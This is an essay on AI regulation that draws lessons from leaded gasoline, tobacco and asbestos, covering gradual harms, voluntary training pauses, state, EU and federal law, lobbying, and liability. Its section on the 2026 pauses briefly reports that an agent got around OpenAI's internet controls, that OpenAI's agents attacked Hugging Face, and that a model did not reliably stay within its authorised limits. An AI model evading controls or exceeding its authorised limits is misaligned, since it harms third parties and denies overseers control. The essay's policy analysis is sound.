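Some of the harm people fear from AI would be slow, much like the harm from lead. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* predicts that low doses of AI will do cumulative damage to people nobody can identify individually. Its example is software that ranks job applicants. A candidate the software rejects outright knows that something has happened, but one it repeatedly ranks slightly too low may lose as much over a career and never find out.

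Three other possible harms have the four properties to different degrees:

- **Dependence** builds up gradually, and a heavy user may not regard it as harm at all. Changing Lanes compares leaded gasoline with an AI companion that absorbs a lonely person's attention and leaves him more isolated. Loneliness has many causes, and lonely people may also be more likely to seek out a chatbot, so researchers would find it hard to say which came first.
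- **Loss of skill** stays hidden for as long as the AI works. In 2025 a team led by Krzysztof Budzyń reported that doctors at four Polish clinics found growths in 28 percent of colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in 22 percent of those they did without it afterwards. This was a comparison over time and not an experiment, so something else may have changed. A patient whose doctor missed a growth would have no way of knowing that AI had anything to do with it.
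- **Psychological injury** can be sudden and have a named victim, as in the lawsuits over teenagers who harmed themselves after using chatbots. Milder effects, such as somewhat more anxiety across a whole population, would show up only in statistics.

There is still little evidence for these harms, and for now the comparison with lead is mostly a warning about what researchers might miss. But researchers have an advantage that Needleman lacked, because a chatbot company can keep a record of every conversation. In principle, that is the best record of exposure anyone has had for a consumer product, though the company decides who may study it and how long to keep it.

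Researchers may also run out of non-users to compare with users. Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested and concluded that it was normal. If almost every schoolchild uses AI, nobody will be able to say how well children would write without it. Studies that begin now could still include children who rarely use it.

The defences that worked for lead would probably work here too. Meta and YouTube have already used one in the lawsuit over addictive design that Kayser-Bril describes. The essay on chemicals notes that the analogy has limits. A chemical stays the same, but a small change to a model can make it much safer or more dangerous, so findings about AI go out of date faster. Restricting what a chatbot may say also raises questions of free expression that do not arise for lead.

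This argument is compatible with the view that a sudden catastrophe would be too obvious to deny. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a catastrophe will happen, but they consider slow damage to jobs, trust and democracy far more important if AI develops as they expect. They later wrote on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that they should have been clearer about how governments should prepare for these diffuse risks.

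### The pauses of 1925 and 2026

In 1925 and again in 2026, companies stopped part of their work after sudden accidents. Ethyl's suspension of sales lasted about thirteen months. The pauses of 2026 were mostly much shorter:

- OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, and its own account, *Path to Astra*, adds that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
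- Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- After an agent got around OpenAI's internet controls on 20 September, the company paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. According to the Associated Press, it said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

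All of these pauses were voluntary. But Ethyl gave up nearly all its sales for a year, whereas the AI companies paused work on future models and kept selling existing ones. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run.

Ethyl also had to wait for a verdict from the Surgeon General's committee, which was publicly funded and could have recommended a ban. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack in 2026, but OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue. The Surgeon General's committee was independent but still reached the wrong answer in 1926, because it had only seven months to study a slow poison. A similar committee might do better with a sudden hazard, because seven months is enough time to learn a lot about how a group of agents escaped.

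In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This decision went further than a pause in training. OpenAI was giving up revenue because of precursor evidence, which no lead or asbestos company is known to have done with a major product. But OpenAI was also under investigation by then and had just had a summer of embarrassing accidents, so it might have decided differently without those pressures.

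### Whether months could matter as much as decades

Thirteen months was a short interruption for leaded gasoline, about 1.5 percent of the 73 years it was on sale for American cars, but it would be a long time for AI. METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model succeeds at half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate it grows by about 8 percent in two weeks, more than triples in seven months and increases more than ninefold in thirteen. These figures are rough, and METR considers its own measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours.

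The faster AI improves, the more a company gains from a short delay. Kehoe needed a laboratory and forty years of research to hold off critics. An AI company might need only a confidentiality agreement, a slow legal review or a late system card to keep a worrying result quiet until its next model came out. By the time an outside group had repeated the result and published it, the company could say that the model was obsolete. Such delays don't require slow-acting harm, as long as the harm arrives before regulators can respond.

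The harm done by a delay depends on whether the damage builds up gradually or happens all at once. With leaded gasoline, every extra year at the peak put about another 200,000 tons of lead into fuel, so the damage grew roughly in proportion to the delay. With a sudden catastrophe, most delays would do no harm, but one might let the catastrophe happen. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent a year, a six-month delay in adopting safeguards adds a risk of about half a percent, and if the chance is 10 percent a year, the same delay adds about 5 percent. A delay of months could therefore matter as much as a delay of decades did with leaded gasoline, but only if the near-term risk is high.

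Amodei forecasts AI agents that could take over the internet, though he has an interest in how governments respond to that forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that businesses are slow to adopt AI for work where mistakes have serious consequences, so a more capable model does not immediately become more dangerous. Their argument is reasonable for accidents among customers, but it does not cover the Hugging Face attack, which happened during OpenAI's own tests, before any customer was involved.

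### Which mechanisms could work for AI

In the table, "sudden" harms include attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and loss of control. "Gradual" harms include dependence, loss of skill and milder psychological injury.

| Mechanism | Properties it needs | Sudden AI harms | Gradual AI harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the research agenda | None, but works best when the cause is hard to trace | Yes, before a disaster | Yes, because companies hold the data on use |
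| Withholding findings | Delay before injury, or victims who do not know what harmed them | Yes, until an outsider is hurt or an employee speaks | Yes, and possibly for years |
| Disputing the evidence | Cause hard to trace, or no injuries yet | Yes for test results, hardly after a disaster | Yes |
| Claiming a safe dose | Gradual accumulation | Only in altered form, as a claim that models below some level of ability are safe | Yes, as a claim that moderate use is harmless |
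| Demanding proof of harm before any restriction | Delay before injury, or victims known only as statistics | Yes, until the first disaster | Yes |
| Leaving the bill to later managers and shareholders | Delay before injury | No, though executives can discount an unlikely disaster almost as heavily | Yes, if claims take years to arrive |
| Blaming workers or users | None, but works best when the cause is hard to trace | Yes, when a person misused the model | Yes |
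| Claiming that there is no alternative | None | Yes, as the argument that a rival would build it anyway | Yes |
| Influencing officials and the rules | None, but easier when victims are only statistics | Yes, though much harder after a disaster | Yes |

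## Whether demands for proof are delaying AI regulation

Opponents of new AI laws often ask for proof of harm first, as Robert Kehoe did for leaded gasoline, and call this "evidence-based policy". Transformer, an AI newsletter, reported a sudden rise in calls for such policy during the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It added that many of the people making these calls doubted that AI would ever pose such risks.

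All sides in this dispute accept that evidence matters, but they disagree about how much a government needs before it acts, and about what it should do when the companies it wants to regulate hold most of the evidence.

### The case for strong evidence first

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued that "highly committal" laws need strong evidence, because a major law aimed at a poorly understood danger could do more harm than good. The seventeen computer scientists and policy scholars published the paper five days before California's governor decided whether to sign SB 1047. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. For example, restricting a chatbot would not protect anyone if the chatbot told would-be poisoners only what they could already find online.

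In the meantime, they favoured more openness from developers, early-warning tests, reports of harmful incidents and perhaps a public register of the most capable models. They also wanted scientists and officials to agree in advance on how lawmakers should respond if a model showed a particular ability or caused a particular kind of harm. People could agree on this even if they disagreed about when such dangers would arrive.

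Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, goes further in an essay with Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they object to basing laws on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the cards in the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor known odds to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If one expert says 10 percent and another says 0.01 percent, the expected damage differs a thousandfold, so an official can justify almost any law by choosing which expert to cite.

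Narayanan and Kapoor especially oppose licences for advanced AI and bans on open-weight models. They argue that such rules would leave the best models with a few companies, and that only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. This objection is serious because that concentration would put the companies much closer to the position Kehoe held on lead. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that should help whether or not AI turns out to be catastrophic, including incident reports and legal protection for outside researchers and whistleblowers.

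### The reply that the companies hold the evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain and fossil fuels. They quote S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run its campaign to cast doubt on the harms of smoking and later regretted it, as saying that "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They also print three unlabelled calls for caution, about cigarettes, climate change and California's AI safety bill SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which.

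The close similarity between the quotations proves little, because an honest scientist and a tobacco lobbyist can both say, sometimes correctly, that the evidence is incomplete.

Their argument about who holds the evidence is much stronger. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published what had caused them, so other developers could not learn from it. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns firms about engineers who report a design fault by email, because an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. DuPont's executives reasoned similarly when they decided to study PFOA's effects on people only after someone sued. A government that waits for evidence before requiring companies to disclose anything may therefore wait indefinitely.

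Casper and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what a company may do, for example by banning a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how a company works and often requires it to produce information, such as a nutrition label. They argue that not knowing the risks can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner.

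They list 15 process measures for AI, most of which would require developers to document something, such as their tests, security, computing power or shutdown plans. Others would protect whistleblowers or create government institutes to study the risks. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted 14 of the 15 at least in part, while the United States had adopted only the measure creating a government institute.

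Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen scholars had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the others had co-founded technology firms. The scholars later added a note saying that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming them, and several named their company roles in a later article. They should have disclosed these ties from the start, since Meta opposed SB 1047, but the ties do not weaken the argument about marginal risk.

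The critics are too confident when they call the cost of a registration rule "practically negligible". That may be true of filling in a form, but fuller reports cost a small firm proportionally more than a large one, and attackers can learn from published test results what a model is good for. Information rules can also become a substitute for action, as the 1926 committee's request for more research on leaded gasoline did. An agreed list of responses, of the kind Bommasani and colleagues proposed, would help prevent this.

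The two groups therefore agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, but they still disagree about dangers that may cause harm before there is clear proof of them. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth, and those successes made it easier for managers to dismiss the engineers' warnings.

### What the California report took from tobacco and energy

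After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. They delivered their report on frontier AI in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of both the report and the 2024 article.

They took two main lessons from tobacco. The first is that lawmakers cannot rely on what a company chooses to say, because cigarette makers paid for public statements stressing uncertainty while their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. The second is that a weak national law can displace stronger state ones. When South Dakota considered putting a skull and crossbones on cigarette packets, the companies lobbied instead for a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Congress required that line from 1966 and overrode stronger state rules. The companies' secrecy eventually cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion, due in the first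 25 years after a 1998 legal settlement, but millions of smokers had already died.

The energy industry is the better parallel for a danger that has not yet arrived. In 1968, researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute warned that burning fossil fuels could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's scientists later made mostly accurate forecasts of warming, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. If outsiders had been able to see and check the climate models, officials could have acted on them long before the damage was obvious.

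The California report says that AI companies may not share the motives of tobacco or oil companies and notes that many have published safety plans. It recommends that governments use the companies' expertise but have independent experts verify their claims.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that was very expensive to train if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. It would also have required them to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and report accidents. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI said it would slow innovation and that Congress should set the rules. Zoe Lofgren and several other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence of models causing mass casualties.

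Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said that AI rules must be based on "empirical evidence and science", and objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them. He also said that the state must not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Lofgren's objection was a reasonable argument against the ban on releasing dangerous models, but a poor one against the audits and accident reports, which would have produced some of the missing evidence.

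More evidence appeared within months. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon.

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's revenue. California probably lost only about a year on disclosure, but it gave up the vetoed bill's outside audits and its ban.

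New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a similar law, in June 2025. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's. They cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Hochul argued that the two states should set a common standard, which does make compliance simpler. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date the act takes effect.

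Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. Some preparation time is reasonable because few firms yet know how to audit a frontier model. But developers will probably have replaced today's models several times before the first audit.

### Europe's postponement

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They complained that the rules were unclear and would make Europe less competitive. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, mainly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late.

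According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Those duties now begin in December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI built into products such as medical devices begin in August 2028, a year later than planned.

The missing standards were a real problem because companies lacked the instructions they needed to comply. But many of the postponed duties involve keeping records and checking for bias, and companies could have started on some of them without finished standards. The postponed duties also cover hiring software, whose harm can go as unnoticed as that of lead, and researchers will now wait longer for the records that might reveal it. The delay did not affect the separate duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which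 began in August 2025.

### Washington and the state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures, and offered voluntary cooperation with federal testers in return. It argued that differing state laws would slow American companies in their race with China. That May, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the ban as too blunt, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them.

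Fifty different state laws would burden companies, especially small ones. But the House bill would have removed the state laws without replacing them, which is worse than what happened with cigarettes, where Congress at least required a weak warning label.

The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose main donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. The group wants one national framework for AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had argued in 2024 that governments should write no new AI rules until they understood the marginal risks. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports AI safety laws. AI companies are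 therefore more divided than the lead and asbestos makers, who usually lobbied as a bloc.

OpenAI's public position changed after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on 9 September the company called for binding national regulation. Eighteen months earlier, it had offered voluntary cooperation. The effect of such a law would depend on whether it added to the state laws or replaced them with something weaker.

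Three weeks later, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord instead. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes its promises of internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce these promises. The accord could reduce the pressure on lawmakers to regulate, as Ethyl's voluntary limit on lead did, although Ethyl never agreed to anything as strong as an outside auditor.

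### What companies tell regulators

When an American agency plans a rule, it usually invites written comments from the public. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to identify every source each comment cited, then compared comments of equal length.

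A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Only private individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same firms, cited about three times as many laws and court cases as businesses.

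Tran and colleagues conclude that companies are not capturing regulators by overwhelming them with technical evidence, at least not through public comments. They also think the results are hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and suggest that those calls may be a way to delay regulation.

The data do not fully support the second conclusion. The business group includes every kind of firm, not only AI developers, and the team did not check whether the firms that asked for more evidence were the ones that cited little. The team also left out reports attached to comments, so a company that attached its own test results would appear to have supplied nothing. It counted a technical report on a developer's website as a website, not as research. The study does show that businesses rarely back their comments with published research, although AI developers employ many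 of the people who write it.

### A test for telling delay from caution

One way to judge a demand for evidence is to check whether the people making it help produce that evidence. If they want to know whether a product is dangerous, they should welcome independent tests and accident reports, but if they only want to delay regulation, they have reason to oppose those too.

Kehoe would have passed a loose version of this test because his laboratory produced plenty of data, even though none of it could have revealed subtle harm. The test should therefore count only evidence that could go against whoever paid for it and that outsiders can check.

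| Who asked for more proof or more time | What they did about the evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | Called for openness, testing and incident reports | Caution |
| Newsom | Commissioned a report, then signed a disclosure law | Mostly caution, though he gave up the audits |
| European companies | Asked for clear standards, but the pause also postponed record-keeping | Mixed |
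| Supporters of the ten-year ban on state laws | Would have blocked state disclosure rules without replacing them | Delay |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047, but later let METR investigate an attack and asked for binding rules | Mixed, and improving |

These judgements concern conduct, not motives. A senator could sincerely believe that state laws would let China overtake the United States in AI, and his vote would still have kept information from the public. The test can also be unfair. An academic who doubts the danger may have no data to offer, and a company may have good reasons to oppose a badly written disclosure rule. The test works best on companies that already hold the data and oppose every rule that would make them share it.

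### Whether lawsuits could do the work instead

If legislators wait, injured people can still sue. Lawsuits probably did more than any regulator to end American asbestos use, and some scholars hope lawsuits could also restrain AI developers.

In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) argues that experience with products such as asbestos and leaded gasoline should guide the law on AI. Leo Strine was chief justice of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. He rejects the common theory that shareholders profit only after a company has paid everyone it owes, because shareholders rarely have to give back their dividends.

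He proposes strict liability for AI, at least at first, so a company would pay for the harm its system caused even if nobody could prove carelessness. He argues that a person wrongly denied a loan by software cannot be expected to show how the software should have worked, and that a company's ignorance of how its own AI works should count against it. If the company put the risky work into a subsidiary with little money, he would have courts pursue the owners, including individual investors if necessary. Pursuing investors would be a drastic change, because limited liability exists to protect them from such claims.

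Under ordinary negligence law, courts could already find an AI company liable for ignoring a well-known voluntary safety standard, even if its rivals ignored it too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes an American case from 1932 about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the owners still lost because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

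Lawsuits work much better for some AI harms than for others. Families have sued chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides, and those cases have a named victim and a record of conversations that jurors can read. OpenAI answered one such suit by blaming the boy's misuse of its product, much as Midgley had blamed the poisoned workers for ignoring instructions. Someone who has slowly lost a skill or missed out on jobs because of AI has no similar record to show a jury. The European Commission proposed a law to help people prove that an AI system had harmed them, but dropped it in early 2025, saying that it saw no prospect of agreement. A newer European product law lets people claim compensation for only certain kinds of harm caused by defective software.

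The main problem with relying on liability to prevent a catastrophe is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. If it cares only about its own losses, it will refuse to spend $1 billion a year on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent ten times that much in expected damage. Manville's victims received a fraction of what they were owed, and after a large enough AI disaster there might be no working court to hear a claim.

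The United States faced the same problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators carry as much insurance as they can get, and the law caps their liability. Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar cap for AI developers that accept strict safety certification. The cap speeds up payment to victims but does nothing to limit the damage, and the public bears whatever the insurance does not cover. Nuclear plants are reasonably safe largely because inspectors can shut them down, and a cap for AI companies would make little sense without inspectors who had the same power.

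In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes instead that courts be allowed to add punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The damages would reflect the larger risk, and the company would pay them before any catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it or shut down the courts. Hugging Face's actual losses may be small, for instance, but a jury could also consider what the same agents might have done to a hospital network. Jurors would have to put a figure on that risk, using the kind of probability estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise as unreliable.

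Lawsuits also uncover internal documents, such as the asbestos makers' letters of 1935. But companies have learned from those cases, and a developer that expects to be sued may tell its engineers to put less in writing. Laws that require developers to record their safety tests and accidents would make that harder, and would give regulators and juries records to examine before the next accident.
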